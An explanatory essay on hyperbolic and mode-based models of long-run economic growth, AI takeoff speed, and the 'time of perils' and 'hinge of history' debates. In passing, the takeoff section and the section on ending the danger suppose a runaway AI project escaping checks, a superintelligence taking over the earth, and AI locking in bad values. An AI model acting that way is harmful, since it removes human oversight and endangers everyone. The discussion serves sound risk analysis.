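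In a more serious passage, von Foerster and colleagues wrote that Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30, and that they themselves could do it to within about ten. Most of this improvement came from being closer to the date. Charlemagne lived about 1,200 years before it and Elizabeth about 450, so the margin of error for each was a quarter of the remaining time. For Napoleon and von Foerster's group, it was about a seventh.

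Models of animal populations usually assume that crowding slows growth, because more animals compete for the same food. Von Foerster and colleagues argued that people can communicate and form coalitions, until humanity is in effect a single player in a game against nature. A bigger coalition plays the game better, so a larger population grows faster. They thought technology would keep up with demand for food for at least three more generations, and that our great-great-grandchildren would therefore be "squeezed to death" rather than starve.

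The paper proposed a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would cut the birth rate to about half its level at the time. Rocha (2026), who discussed the paper with von Foerster, says in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation* that von Foerster meant the formula to show that a society able to regulate itself will not keep following its past trend. On that reading, the failure of the forecast confirms the argument. Births per woman did fall by half, from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s, although parents mostly made this change without a control mechanism.

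### Why the curve reaches infinity

The strange part of the formula, a finite date for an infinite quantity, follows from one assumption. Let *y* be the size of a population or an economy, and suppose its growth rate is *s* *y*ᴮ, where *s* and *B* are constants. Then

d*y*/d*t* = *s* *y*¹⁺ᴮ

Dividing both sides by *y*¹⁺ᴮ and integrating gives

*y*⁻ᴮ = *y*₀⁻ᴮ − *sBt*

where *y*₀ is the starting size. If *B* is positive, the left side shrinks towards zero as *y* grows. The right side falls in a straight line, so it reaches zero at a definite time, *t* = *y*₀⁻ᴮ/(*sB*), and at that time *y* is infinite. If *B* is zero, the growth rate is constant and the result is an ordinary exponential, which never gets there.

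Any positive *B* is enough for a singularity, and a small one only postpones it, because each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the last one took. When *B* is 1, that fraction is half. If the first doubling takes 32 years, the next take 16, 8, 4 and so on, and infinitely many doublings fit into 64 years. When *B* is 0.1, each doubling takes 93% as long as the last, and the infinite series fits into about fifteen times the length of the first.

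No real quantity becomes infinite, so the formula must fail before the date when it predicts infinity. It could fail after another thousandfold increase or, as it did for population, after less than one more tripling.

### More people, more ideas

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer gave a better explanation of the curve than coalitions. He started from the fact that everyone can use an idea at once, unlike a field or a plough. If each person has some small chance of inventing something useful, a population twice as large produces twice as many inventions, and everyone can use all of them.

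The second half of the argument comes from Thomas Malthus. For most of history, extra food led to extra people, and income per person stayed near subsistence. Suppose output is *A* *P*ᵅ, where *A* is the level of technology, *P* is population and α is less than 1 because land is fixed. If output per person stays at subsistence, *P*¹⁻ᵅ must be proportional to *A*, so population grows 1/(1 − α) times as fast as technology. If technology's growth rate is proportional to population, then population's growth rate is too, and *B* is 1. Von Foerster and colleagues had found nearly the same value by fitting a curve.

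Kremer tested this on population estimates going back a million years, and estimated *B* at between 1.0 and 1.2 depending on the version. He also used a natural experiment. At the end of the last ice age, rising seas cut off the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island from one another. By about 1500, the Old World, the largest, had the most advanced technology, the others ranked broadly by size, and the people of Flinders Island, the smallest, had died out. This is probably the best evidence for the theory, because it doesn't depend on guesses about ancient populations. But there are only five cases, and the Old World also had most of the plants and animals worth domesticating.

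### An economic explosion in 2047

*On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020) applied the same idea to gross world product, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. David Roodman, then an economist at the American grant-maker Open Philanthropy, noticed a flaw in earlier work, including Kremer's. Researchers had fitted a smooth curve and treated deviations from it as independent errors, but in an accelerating economy a shock also affects later growth. A plague that kills inventors in one century, for example, lowers growth in the next. Roodman borrowed equations from finance in which random shocks arrive continuously and affect everything that follows, so the model produces a range of possible histories.

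His preferred version starts in 10,000 BC and estimates *B* at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so each doubling of output takes 68% as long as the one before. Starting from 2019, the median date at which simulated output becomes infinite is 2047, give or take eight years, and the probability that it never does is about 10⁻⁶⁹. That probability is so low because the economy in the model is already so large. It doesn't account for the possibility that the equations are wrong, and Roodman himself calls the projection implausible.

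Changing the data moves the date less than one might expect. Adding estimates back to a million BC gives 2041, or 2060 if the model also uses every year since 1950 instead of one in ten. Using population alone gives 2175, because falling birth rates lower the estimate of growth. With the longer series, only about 2% of simulated histories that start in a million BC ever take off. In the rest humanity dwindles, which would make civilization a fluke. Roodman suspects that the model is too simple to cover the time before language.

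The more important problem is that the model fits the past two centuries poorly. Roodman checked where each observation fell in the range that the model had predicted from the previous observation. If the shocks were independent, high and low results would be mixed together. Instead, the observations for 1820, 1870 and 1913 were progressively higher in their predicted ranges, and those since 1960 were progressively lower. The model predicted neither the burst of growth nor the lull that followed. Without the random shocks, a curve that explodes in 2047 implies growth of about 6.5% a year in 2019, but actual growth was about 3%.

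Roodman thinks the result is useful because it shows how much standard theory assumes. Textbook models produce steady growth because the economist feeds in a labour force and a technology that already grow steadily. If all the inputs depend on output, constant growth almost never occurs, and the economy either decays or explodes. In one pair of simulations, the first economy took off around 1800. The second, which started with about a third of one percent less of everything except population, never escaped poverty. In another version, where production uses up natural resources, output shot upwards, exhausted the resources and fell to zero.

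He concludes that the infinities may show "that the human project is intrinsically unstable", with a boom and a collapse both possible. This claim is easier to defend than a predicted date, and it is a fair objection to treating 2% or 3% growth as a law of nature. But it is much less informative, because a reader who accepts it learns to expect surprises without learning which kind or when.

### Hanson's three modes

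Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, had already proposed a different shape. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, modelled world output over two million years as a few "modes", each with its own constant doubling time. A new mode starts small inside the old economy, and the overall growth rate jumps when the new part becomes large enough to matter. The version he preferred, from a revision in 2000, has three modes:

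| Mode | Doubling time | Begins to dominate | Doublings of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 2,000,000 BC | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 2020 | more than 9.2 so far |

The odd-looking date of 2020 for industry comes from a setting in the model for how sharply one mode replaces another. Farming competed with hunting for the same land, and in the fitted model it took over abruptly. Industry and farming helped each other, so the model blends them over centuries, and the industry part overtakes the farming part only around 2020. In a rougher version without this setting, Hanson needed an extra mode between farming and industry, starting around 1730 with a doubling time of 58 years.

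Each mode in the table grew about 150 to 250 times as fast as the one before. If the next jump is about as large, the economy will double every one to two and a half weeks. To estimate when it will come, Hanson assumed that modes last for a similar number of doublings. One way of counting gives 1976 or 1996, so the jump should already have come, while another gives 2067 or 2075. If he includes the growth of animal brains as a mode before hunting, he can also get 2072 or 2120. He called the growth-rate estimate "remarkably precise", but it rests on three ratios, one of which comes from animal brain sizes.

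Hanson tested his method by using only data up to 1900 to estimate how much output would grow in the twentieth century. The four-mode version gave a factor of 35 and the preferred version 22, against an actual factor of 37. Many ten-year economic forecasts have done worse, but the preferred version has done badly since. It predicted growth of about 5.5% a year in 2020, when the industrial part would equal the older part and growth would be halfway between their two rates. Output took 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019, so neither the jump model nor the curve predicted the slowdown.

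Hanson's growth modes fit the past much more closely than a simple hyperbola, with an average error of 1.7% compared with 10%. But they have eight adjustable numbers and a hyperbola has only two or three, so the closer fit is unsurprising. Roodman's deeper objection is that nothing in the equations causes a new mode to begin. Taken literally, they imply that industry already existed in some tiny form two million years ago, doubling every few years but still too small to notice. Hanson's looser explanation is that some kinds of growth become possible only once the economy reaches a certain size. This is sensible, but he did not build it into the model.

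If Hanson's pattern of jumps kept repeating, the economy would become infinite in a finite time, as it does on the curve. Nine doublings at 6.3 years each take 57 years, nine at two weeks each take four months, and nine at the next mode's speed take less than a day. Hanson considers an endless series unreasonable and argues only that growth has sped up abruptly several times and might do so once more.

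### How much the ancient numbers can bear

Both pictures depend on how many people lived in 5000 BC, which nobody knows. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford, reviewed the evidence and found very little support for a long-standing hyperbolic trend. He traced Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to what seems to be a single speculative paragraph in an older book.

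Kremer and Roodman both relied on the *Atlas of World Population History*, which Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones published in 1978. McEvedy and Jones acknowledged that almost no data exist for Germany's population before the late Middle Ages, but they still gave figures going back to AD 1. They defended their world total for AD 1 partly by saying that it fitted the kind of rising curve everyone expected. Anyone who uses such figures to find the shape of the curve is partly recovering the shape that McEvedy and Jones had in mind.

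An error in a single population estimate can make a slowdown look like acceleration. The atlas gives a population of about 4 million in 10,000 BC, 170 million in AD 1 and 425 million in 1500. On these figures, the population doubled every 1,850 years in the first period and every 1,130 years in the second, which is the acceleration Kremer's theory predicts. If the true figure for AD 1 was 255 million, the doubling times become 1,670 and 2,030 years, and growth slowed. An error of that size is well inside the 75% margin for AD 1 given by the source Roodman used for his uncertainty estimates.

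Garfinkel also looked at archaeological data, chiefly counts of radiocarbon-dated remains, which researchers use to roughly estimate a region's population. He judged these data better grounded than the atlas and weakly in tension with a hyperbola. When he fitted population figures up to 1700, he could not rule out that *B* was zero, though he put little weight on a result from such bad data. His genetic datasets were also weak evidence, because they measured "effective" population, a technical quantity that can fall while the number of people rises. A commenter pointed this out, and Garfinkel largely accepted it.

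Garfinkel leans towards what he calls a phase transition, in which something about the growth process changed around the Industrial Revolution. Most prominent economic historians hold some version of this view. Robert Allen, for example, argues that high wages and cheap coal made it worth inventing labour-saving machines in Britain, and that the process then sustained itself and spread. Garfinkel adds that if population size were what mattered, China should have led, since it had roughly thirty times Britain's population and comparable technology. Countries with similar populations also grow at very different rates. South Korea has grown perhaps ten times as fast as North Korea for much of its history, and nobody attributes that difference to population size.

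Roodman replied in the comments that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether *B* equals 1, whereas any positive value leads to a singularity. Garfinkel agreed that this was the more important question. Roodman also argued that "technology", as economists use the term, already includes institutions and culture, since it covers whatever affects how much a society gets from its inputs. More people may mean more societies trying out different arrangements and copying the ones that work. His projected dates for the explosion hardly depend on the ancient figures. When he shifted all those figures up or down by their margins of error, the median date stayed between 2043 and 2050.

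Both men are right, but about different claims. The poor data badly weaken Kremer's explanation, because only data from the centuries before industry can show whether growth was already accelerating for his reasons. They cast little doubt on the fact that growth is far faster now than in 5000 BC, which is the main basis for Roodman's extrapolation. Garfinkel did not find his own view reassuring either. He wrote that if the growth rate has jumped twice, a reasonable estimate of the chance of at least one more jump is above 50%, and that people on either side should have their "seatbelts buckled". That estimate has no deadline, however, so the next jump could be thousands of years away.

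### Birth rates and artificial researchers

If Kremer's loop explains even part of the acceleration, it also suggests why the acceleration stopped. In the loop, more people produce more ideas, more ideas raise output, and more output supports a larger population. The last link broke as countries grew richer, because parents had fewer children and extra output raised incomes instead of population. This break is central to *1960*, in which the American psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2019) argues that a singularity was on its way until population growth slowed in the 1960s and cancelled it.

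The timing fits, since population growth peaked in that decade and Roodman's observations start to fall below his model's predictions at the same time. The mathematics fits too, since Roodman finds that steady growth becomes possible once some important input no longer depends on output. But Alexander overstates how regular earlier growth was when he describes economic progress as a "near-perfect straight line" pointing at the early twenty-first century for all of history. The ancient part of that line is mostly guesses. The American record doesn't fit neatly either. Population growth in the United States has fallen from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7%, while income per person kept growing at about 1.7% a year.

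AI could repair the broken link, because a company can turn money into machines without waiting for the population to grow. On this argument, which Alexander also makes, output would once again fund more researchers, whose ideas would raise output further. Given enough factories and electricity, a machine workforce could also double in months, whereas a human one needs decades.

A toy model shows how strong this feedback is. Suppose machines can do every job, so that output is *AK*, where *K* is the stock of machines and *A* is the level of technology. If owners reinvest a share *s* of output, the stock of machines grows at the rate *sA*, so growth speeds up whenever technology improves. Growth still accelerates if each idea is harder to find than the last, the usual reason for expecting a slowdown, but it does so more gradually.

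The weak point is the assumption that machines can do every job. Suppose some fixed input, such as land or work that only people are allowed to do, accounts for a tenth of production. Output becomes *AK*⁰·⁹, and technology has to improve by about 7% for every doubling of the machines just to keep growth constant. That is a modest requirement, but it becomes demanding if nothing can substitute for the fixed input, which is then a bottleneck of the kind Thorstad described. Most disagreement among economists about explosive growth is about how easily the last few tasks can be automated. Experience with AI systems in laboratories, factories and offices can help answer that question, but population estimates from antiquity can't.

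### Fast and slow takeoff

People who work on AI risk have the same argument about "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. They disagree about whether it takes days, years or decades.

In 2008 Hanson debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, on a blog they shared. Yudkowsky expected an intelligence explosion inside a single AI project, which would overtake the rest of the world, possibly within days or weeks. Hanson replied that farming and industry, the earlier growth modes in his account, had each transformed the world by spreading across many places, without any single farm or factory taking over. Yudkowsky objected that the resemblance was superficial. He argued that the human brain had done the inventing in every earlier transition and had not changed, whereas an AI that rewrote itself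 would change the intelligence behind the growth.

Hanson predicts an economy that doubles every two weeks, but he rejects a fast takeoff in Yudkowsky's sense. He and Yudkowsky disagree more about how concentrated the change would be than about its speed. This matters for safety because thousands of firms that speed up together can check one another, while a single runaway project may have no rivals able to check it.

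In 2018, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Even a slow takeoff would therefore bring faster economic growth than any in history. He expected a slow takeoff because he thought someone would probably build an AI that is quite good at improving itself, and people would use it, before anyone built one that is extremely good at it.

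Any hyperbola with *B* below 2 passes Christiano's test. With Roodman's value of 0.55, the four-year doubling ends more than five years before the one-year doubling begins. With Kremer's value of about 1, the gap is two years. An abrupt jump from today's growth to a doubling time of two weeks fails the test. The gradual jump Hanson plotted is a borderline case, because in his example the new mode first becomes noticeable in 2041, and by 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

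Christiano also joined the argument over Garfinkel's post, defending the curve. He accepted that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 were probably worthless, but thought that dropping them mainly returned everyone to their starting assumptions, and that the better data since 1500 showed continuous acceleration. He described how a smooth process could produce something like a jump. An automated part of the economy that doubled every year or two would go unnoticed at 1% of the total. At 10%, it would add about five percentage points to world growth, and a year or two later it would add ten. Britain may have been an example, since it was small and had been pulling ahead for some time before this was visible in the world totals. Christiano still thought that such a process in AI would probably meet his test for a slow takeoff.

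### Replacing the curve with jumps

The premise to replace here is the one about speed in the five-premise argument for AI risk. The rival views are that growth has followed a rising curve, come in a few great jumps, or been steady.

If growth follows the rising curve, a great acceleration is close to certain unless something breaks the trend. With Roodman's exponent, growth passes 5% a year about 36 years before the explosion, 10% about 18 years before, and 100% less than two years before. World growth today is about 3%, so people would have decades to see growth rising and prepare.

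Replacing the curve with jumps lowers the probability of a radical acceleration from near certainty to something like Garfinkel's better-than-even chance, with no date attached. The acceleration remains possible, so anyone who thinks it deserves preparation should think so on either view. With a jump, however, there would be almost no warning. In Hanson's example, growth rises by less than half of one percent of its previous rate in the year before the jump becomes noticeable, an increase no statistical office could detect. A government that planned to act when growth reached 10% would have well over a decade if growth followed the curve, but perhaps two or three years if it jumped. Waiting for visible signs of trouble before acting is therefore reasonable if growth follows a curve but reckless if it comes in jumps.

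Steady growth is the harder test because it removes the historical support altogether. If the Industrial Revolution was a single event and the world economy will settle at the 2.5% a year or less that Roodman describes as the conventional forecast, the case for an explosion rests entirely on the claim that machines can replace researchers and most other workers. That claim can stand without the history, since the feedback from output to machines works the same way whether or not ancient growth was hyperbolic. Karnofsky's *A note on historical economic growth* concedes that the past is an "ambiguous" fit with accelerating growth, although he uses that picture in his own argument for the importance of this century. Without the history, the case loses its reply to someone who says that growth never accelerates like this, which is that two past accelerations, however badly measured, are enough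 to show that it does.

World output may also be the wrong thing to watch. Anton Howes, a historian of the Industrial Revolution who joined the discussion of Garfinkel's post, observed that an astonishing improvement in manufacturing in 1300 would barely have changed measured output, because nearly everyone worked in farming. AI research is also a tiny share of the economy, so it could speed up a hundredfold inside a few companies before the growth figures changed. In that case, even if growth follows a smooth curve, any warning would have to come from the laboratories.

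## The claim that this century is uniquely dangerous and uniquely important

Some writers who expect growth or AI to speed up also conclude that this is the most important time in human history. They argue that an existential catastrophe is unusually likely now and that, if humanity survives, the danger will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. Philosophers call these two claims together the time of perils hypothesis. It combines a punctuated view of history with a belief in progress, since the danger ends only if someone becomes wise or capable enough to end it.

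### From Parfit to Ord

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everyone. He thought the second would be many times worse, because it would also prevent all the lives that might have followed. In the same book he wrote that "the next few centuries will be the most important in human history", and in 2011 he called the present "the hinge of history". MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, points out that Parfit never argued in print for the claim that our time is so important. Parfit did give one reason in a 2015 talk, saying that until people have settled other planets, a large asteroid could end human history.

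The phrase "time of perils" comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan's *Pale Blue Dot* (1994). Sagan imagined a sequence that might occur on many planets, in which life evolves, intelligence emerges, science gives intelligent beings the power to destroy themselves, and some civilizations learn to limit that power while others perish. He wrote as if this were a general pattern, but he could observe only one civilization, which had not yet completed the sequence.

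In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at one in six, with AI accounting for almost two thirds of that risk. He put all natural risks together, including asteroids and supervolcanoes, at only one in ten thousand. Ord's figures are judgements, and other careful people have given far lower ones. But they explain why people who hold this view care so much about technology, because they imply that nearly all the danger is man-made and recent.

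### Why present growth cannot last

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, calls this potentially the most important century, and his argument starts with economic growth. In *This Can't Go On*, he supposes that the world economy keeps growing at 2% a year, doubling about every 35 years. After 8,200 years it would be about 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size. The galaxy contains fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, and nobody could travel beyond it in that time, so each atom would have to support several economies as large as today's. He concludes that growth must eventually stagnate, explode and then hit its limits, or collapse.

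Some readers objected that creativity could keep improving life without using more material. Karnofsky answered them in a follow-up, *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*. Their objection would be a good argument against a limit on the next doubling or two of the economy, but here creativity would have to multiply the value of each atom by a number with about seventy zeros.

The calculation limits only the rate of growth, though. At 0.5% a year, the economy would take more than 32,000 years to reach the same size.

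The argument that fast growth must end also gives little reason to single out this century. If growth at today's pace can last at most another 82 centuries, then this is one of the 80 or so fastest-growing centuries there will ever be, as Karnofsky says. That is a real distinction, since our species has existed for two or three thousand centuries. But if fast growth were equally likely to end in any of the 82, the chance of its ending in this one would be 1.2%, and it might end in a gentle slowdown that harms nobody. In *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?*, Karnofsky responds to the reaction "call me in a few thousand years" by saying that he tries to think like an observer who is billions of years old. Such an observer would see everything since the first farms as recent, so this perspective can't distinguish the twenty-first century from the fortieth.

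Karnofsky uses AI to argue that this century, and not just this era, is remarkable. An economy that doubled every year would reach the same limits within about 250 years, and one that doubled every month would reach them within 20. If AI soon starts growth like that, the limits and whatever comes with them will also arrive soon. The argument for this century therefore rests on forecasts of AI, and the 8,200-year calculation shows only that steady growth is not the natural state of things.

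### Thorstad's model

Thorstad, who also doubts that there will be an intelligence explosion, argues in *High risk, low reward* that high existential risk can be a reason against working to reduce it. He is addressing people who believe both that existential risk is high, say 20% this century, and that reducing it has astronomical value, far beyond fighting poverty or disease.

His starting model, which he takes from Ord, makes three assumptions. Every century of human existence has the same value *v*, every century carries the same risk *r*, and a catastrophe ends all value for ever. A century counts only if humanity survives it, so the expected value of the future is

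*v*[(1 − *r*) + (1 − *r*)² + (1 − *r*)³ + …] = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

At a risk of 20% the future is worth four centuries, and at 0.1% it is worth 999.

Now suppose someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, and leaves later risks unchanged. Humanity's chance of surviving the century rises by *fr*. Survivors get this century, worth *v*, and the future after it, worth *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, for a total of *v*/*r*. The gain is therefore *fr* times *v*/*r*, or *fv*. It does not depend on *r*, because a higher risk means there is more risk to remove but less future to save, and these two effects cancel exactly.

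Cutting this century's risk by 10% is therefore worth a tenth of a century whether the risk is 20% or 2%, and even eliminating it is worth only one century. That is still a great deal by ordinary standards, since cutting the risk of extinction from 20% to 18% would save 160 million expected lives in a population of eight billion. But it isn't astronomical, and Thorstad suggests that an action that lowered the risk by a trillionth would be worth less than lifting several people out of poverty.

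He then changes the assumptions to see whether reducing risk could still have astronomical value. If he measures cuts in percentage points instead of as fractions of the risk, pessimism makes them less valuable, because going from 20% to 19% is worth a tenth as much as going from 2% to 1%. An action that lowers the risk by 10% in *every* future century is worth five ninths of a century at a starting risk of 20%. If the value of a century grows with the square of the time elapsed, a 10% cut this century is worth 4.5 centuries at a risk of 20%, and almost 50,000 at a risk of 0.2%.

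The change that does work is to let the danger end. Suppose the risk is *r* for *N* centuries, counting this one, and a much lower *q* in every century after that. A safe future is then worth *S* = *v*(1 − *q*)/*q*, and cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* is worth

*fv*[1 − (1 − *r*)ᴺ] + *fr*(1 − *r*)ᴺ⁻¹*S*

The left-hand part of the formula is the gain during the dangerous period and never exceeds *fv*. The right-hand part is the gain from a better chance of reaching safety. With *r* at 20%, *f* at 10% and *q* at 0.1%, *S* is 999 centuries. If the danger ends with this century, the total gain is 0.02 + 19.98, or 20 centuries. If it lasts twenty centuries, humanity has about a 1% chance of surviving it, and the same cut in risk gains 0.4 of a century.

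| Danger lasts | Later risk 1% | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 2 | 20 | 200 |
| 2 centuries | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| 5 centuries | 0.9 | 8.3 | 82 |
| 20 centuries | 0.1 | 0.4 | 3 |
| 50 centuries | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Thorstad's table starts at two centuries, but his formula also covers a single century. The text of his preprint gives 160 centuries for a two-century danger followed by a risk of 0.1%. His formula and table give 16 centuries for that case, and 160 for a later risk of 0.01%.

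In this version, pessimism can strengthen the case for reducing risk. If the danger ends with this century, a higher risk makes reducing it more valuable, because the future after that is safe however bad the present is. If the danger lasts longer, for *N* centuries, the value peaks when the risk per century, *r*, is roughly 1/*N*, or 20% for five centuries and 5% for twenty. Thorstad's paradox therefore holds when the danger is permanent or long, but reverses when it is short.

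The assumption about value matters almost as much. Suppose the risk stays at 20% forever, but every later century is worth a thousand times as much as this one because AI has brought explosive growth and there are far more people or digital minds. A 10% cut in this century's risk is then worth as much as 80 centuries like this one, even without a time of perils. Thorstad doubts such growth because demographers expect the population to shrink and settling space would be slow, but someone who expects an economic explosion has no reason to accept either point.

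### What might end the danger

Anyone who believes new technology has made the world dangerous has to explain why newer technology won't make it worse. Sagan and Ord hope humanity will become wiser, and Ord compares it to an adolescent who will grow more prudent, patient and united. Thorstad fairly complains that neither says much about why this should happen or how quickly. His example is unity. India and China each have over 15% of the world's people, so merging all countries into a single actor would multiply either country's stake in human survival by less than seven. For the United States, with about 4%, the factor would be about twenty-five. By comparison, risk would have to fall two-hundredfold to get from 20% to 0.1%.

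In Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2020 growth model, extra consumption matters less to people as they get richer and staying alive matters more, so a rational society moves workers and researchers into safety. Under some conditions, existential risk rises for a few centuries and then falls towards zero. Thorstad considers this among the best arguments for a time of perils, but notes that the risk in the model comes from consumption, whereas the risks that worry Ord come from technology. Safety research can also be dangerous, since equipment for steering asteroids away from the earth can also steer them towards it. The result also assumes that society allocates its resources optimally, which is unlikely when each country bears only part of the cost.

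Settling other planets would mostly protect against natural disasters, which make up a tiny part of Ord's estimate of total existential risk. Thorstad finds it hard to imagine that a few colonists on Mars could stop a superintelligence that had taken over the earth.

In a footnote he sets aside the possibility that AI itself will end the danger, because he thinks it needs more space than one paper allows. That is reasonable, but it leaves out the version of the claim that most people worried about AI believe. They think an aligned AI, meaning one whose aims match human aims, could provide the wisdom Sagan found missing. It could design vaccines and defences, detect secret weapons programmes and enforce treaties. Such a system might exist within decades, rather than the centuries that growth in human virtue might take, and this would put the world in the top row of the table.

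For this reply to work, alignment must succeed, and the AI or the people directing it must also be able to control every other serious risk, including the risk from rival AIs with different aims. That control must last. A later risk of 0.1% per century implies an expected future of about a thousand centuries, and no human institution has survived for more than a few dozen. Software can be copied exactly, so it might avoid the decay that ruins dynasties, but exact copying would also preserve its mistakes. MacAskill uses "value lock-in" for the point at which somebody gains the power to fix their values in place indefinitely. A lock-in of bad values would itself be an existential catastrophe, so the event that ends the time of perils is also the worst danger in it.

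Getting through the dangerous period quickly may not be safe either. If the risk comes from inventions rather than from the passing of years, then AI that compressed twenty centuries of dangerous inventions into one would leave humanity with the same 1% chance of survival.

However, this reply can matter even to someone who thinks it is unlikely to be right. Someone who gives it a 10% chance, and otherwise expects a constant risk of 20%, would value the 10% cut at about two centuries. Someone who gives it only a 1% chance, but thinks the later risk would be one in a million per century, would value the cut at 200 centuries. This is a serious answer to Thorstad, but it makes the conclusion depend on a small probability of an enormous benefit, and many philosophers distrust any reasoning that lets such probabilities outweigh everything else.

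### How likely is any century to be the most influential?

William MacAskill, a philosopher and one of the founders of effective altruism, challenged the claim on different grounds. He shares Parfit's concern for the far future, and he asked whether people with that concern should spend their money now or save it. Money that earns 5% a year for 200 years grows about 17,000-fold, so spending now makes sense only if present opportunities are exceptionally good. MacAskill therefore defined the influence of a time as the expected good a person can do by directly spending a unit of resources then.

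William MacAskill first published his argument online in 2019, as *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* He argues that if civilization lasts for a million centuries, only one of them can be the most influential, and before looking at any evidence we should consider each equally likely. Even if only the first tenth of those centuries are candidates, the chance that it is this one is 1 in 100,000. The later version counts people instead. If a hundred trillion people are still to come, a given person's chance of being among the million most influential is 1 in 100 million.

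Evidence often overcomes a low starting probability, as when someone deals out a shuffled pack of cards and sees an order that had almost no chance of appearing. MacAskill replies that living at the hinge of history is more like dealing the whole pack in perfect order, which should make the dealer suspect that nobody shuffled it. People who seem to be living at the most important moment ever should likewise suspect their own reasoning. He supposes that one ordinary century in a hundred would seem to be the hinge, and lists the rise of Christianity, the Reformation and the world wars among the times that might have seemed so. The appearance of living at the hinge then multiplies the odds by a hundred, which raises a starting probability of 1 in 100,000 to only about 1 in 1,000. His own estimate of the probability that this century is the hinge was between 0.1% and 1%.

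One of his examples of this bias is Li Si, an adviser who urged the king of Qin in the third century BC to conquer the other Chinese states because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". The example is awkward because Li Si was exaggerating but was right that the moment was important. The king did unify China, and although his dynasty fell within about fifteen years, the idea of a single empire lasted for two thousand years.

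Ord replied beneath the 2019 post that its conclusion depended almost entirely on the starting probability, which he thought was wrong. Extinction and lock-in can each happen only once, so he argued that earlier centuries should get more weight. He used Laplace's rule, under which 2,000 centuries of human history without such an event imply a chance of about 1 in 2,000 for the next century. About a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, so measuring history in lives instead of years raises the chance to roughly 5%, or 2.5% on a variant of the rule that Ord prefers. Ordinary evidence could easily raise either of these higher figures above 10%.

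MacAskill objected, correctly, that the answer depends on when one starts counting. Counting from the first farms, some 120 centuries ago, gives less than 1%, and counting two centuries of industry gives 25%. He also showed that the rule fails when applied to the "most influential person". In a world that will contain exactly three people, the rule gives them chances that add up to 75%, although one of them must be the most influential. Ord answered that he would not use the rule for any superlative, only for events that cannot happen again once they have happened. He added that MacAskill's method proves too much, because it makes extinction or lock-in in the next century almost impossible before considering any evidence, such as what weapons exist.

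Ord has the stronger argument about extinction. MacAskill's low figure depends on assuming a very long future, which is the point in dispute. Mogensen (2022) points out in *The hinge of history hypothesis* that MacAskill's version of the claim includes the premise that humanity survives to fill the galaxy, whereas Parfit called this time decisive because survival was uncertain. If *N* is the number of people still to come, in millions, the right starting probability of being among the top million is the average of 1/*N* over all possible futures, not 1 divided by the average *N*. A 10% chance that the present generation is the last makes this probability at least 1 in 77,000, about thirteen orders of magnitude above the lowest of MacAskill's figures.

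The figure of 1 in 77,000 is so small partly because it combines two questions, how influential a generation is and how influential one person within it is. Even if a generation of 7.7 billion were certain to be the most influential ever, a randomly chosen member would have only a 1 in 7,700 chance of being in the top million.

MacAskill's other argument, which doesn't depend on starting probabilities, is that we should leave our money to our descendants because knowledge is still growing. A well-meaning European in 1600 believed in witches, had no idea how long humanity might last, and could have done little about it anyway, so it would have been better to leave the money to us. This is a linear-progress argument, and a good one if humanity survives long enough for our descendants to receive the money. Mogensen adds that spending and investing are hard to distinguish, since nearly anything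 done for the sake of the far future could count as an investment.

MacAskill also grants that the present is unusual in important ways, above all in its rapid growth. If someone gives a 10% chance that the most influential century is one of fast growth, and spreads that chance evenly over Karnofsky's 82 centuries, this century gets about 0.12%. That is within MacAskill's range, and it shows again that fast growth distinguishes an era rather than a single century.

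By 2025 William MacAskill had largely changed his mind. He told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, that he now took seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years. He thought people who reasoned from the details of Covid, solar power and AI had predicted better than people who relied on broad historical trends, though he regretted not having kept a formal score. He also said that superforecasters did not share many of his new views. He suggested that this decade in particular might be special because investment in AI is going from a tiny share of the economy to a large one, which can happen only once. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which he wrote with a colleague, considers AI that produces a century of technological progress in a few years. He thought the new evidence about AI was strong enough to outweigh his earlier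 reasoning about starting probabilities, without making that reasoning invalid.

### Is it the end of the world again?

A short period of trial, followed by either ruin or a vast and happy future, is a familiar story. Critics call it religious belief about the end times without the theology.

The German philosopher Karl Löwith argued in *Meaning in History* (1949) that the Greeks and Romans mostly saw history as a cycle, and that Judaism and Christianity gave it a goal. In his account, modern believers in progress, including Condorcet and Marx, kept this goal without the God who had guaranteed it. John Gray, a British political philosopher, extended the argument to politics in *Black Mass* (2007), which treats modern revolutionary movements as episodes in the history of religion. Gray accepts that scientific knowledge accumulates, but he denies that ethical and political gains do, because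 they can always be lost. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, applied a similar analysis to AI in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). He found the main elements of ancient apocalyptic texts in the writings of Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec: a world divided between good and bad, a coming transformation that ends the division, and perfected bodies for those who enter the new age.

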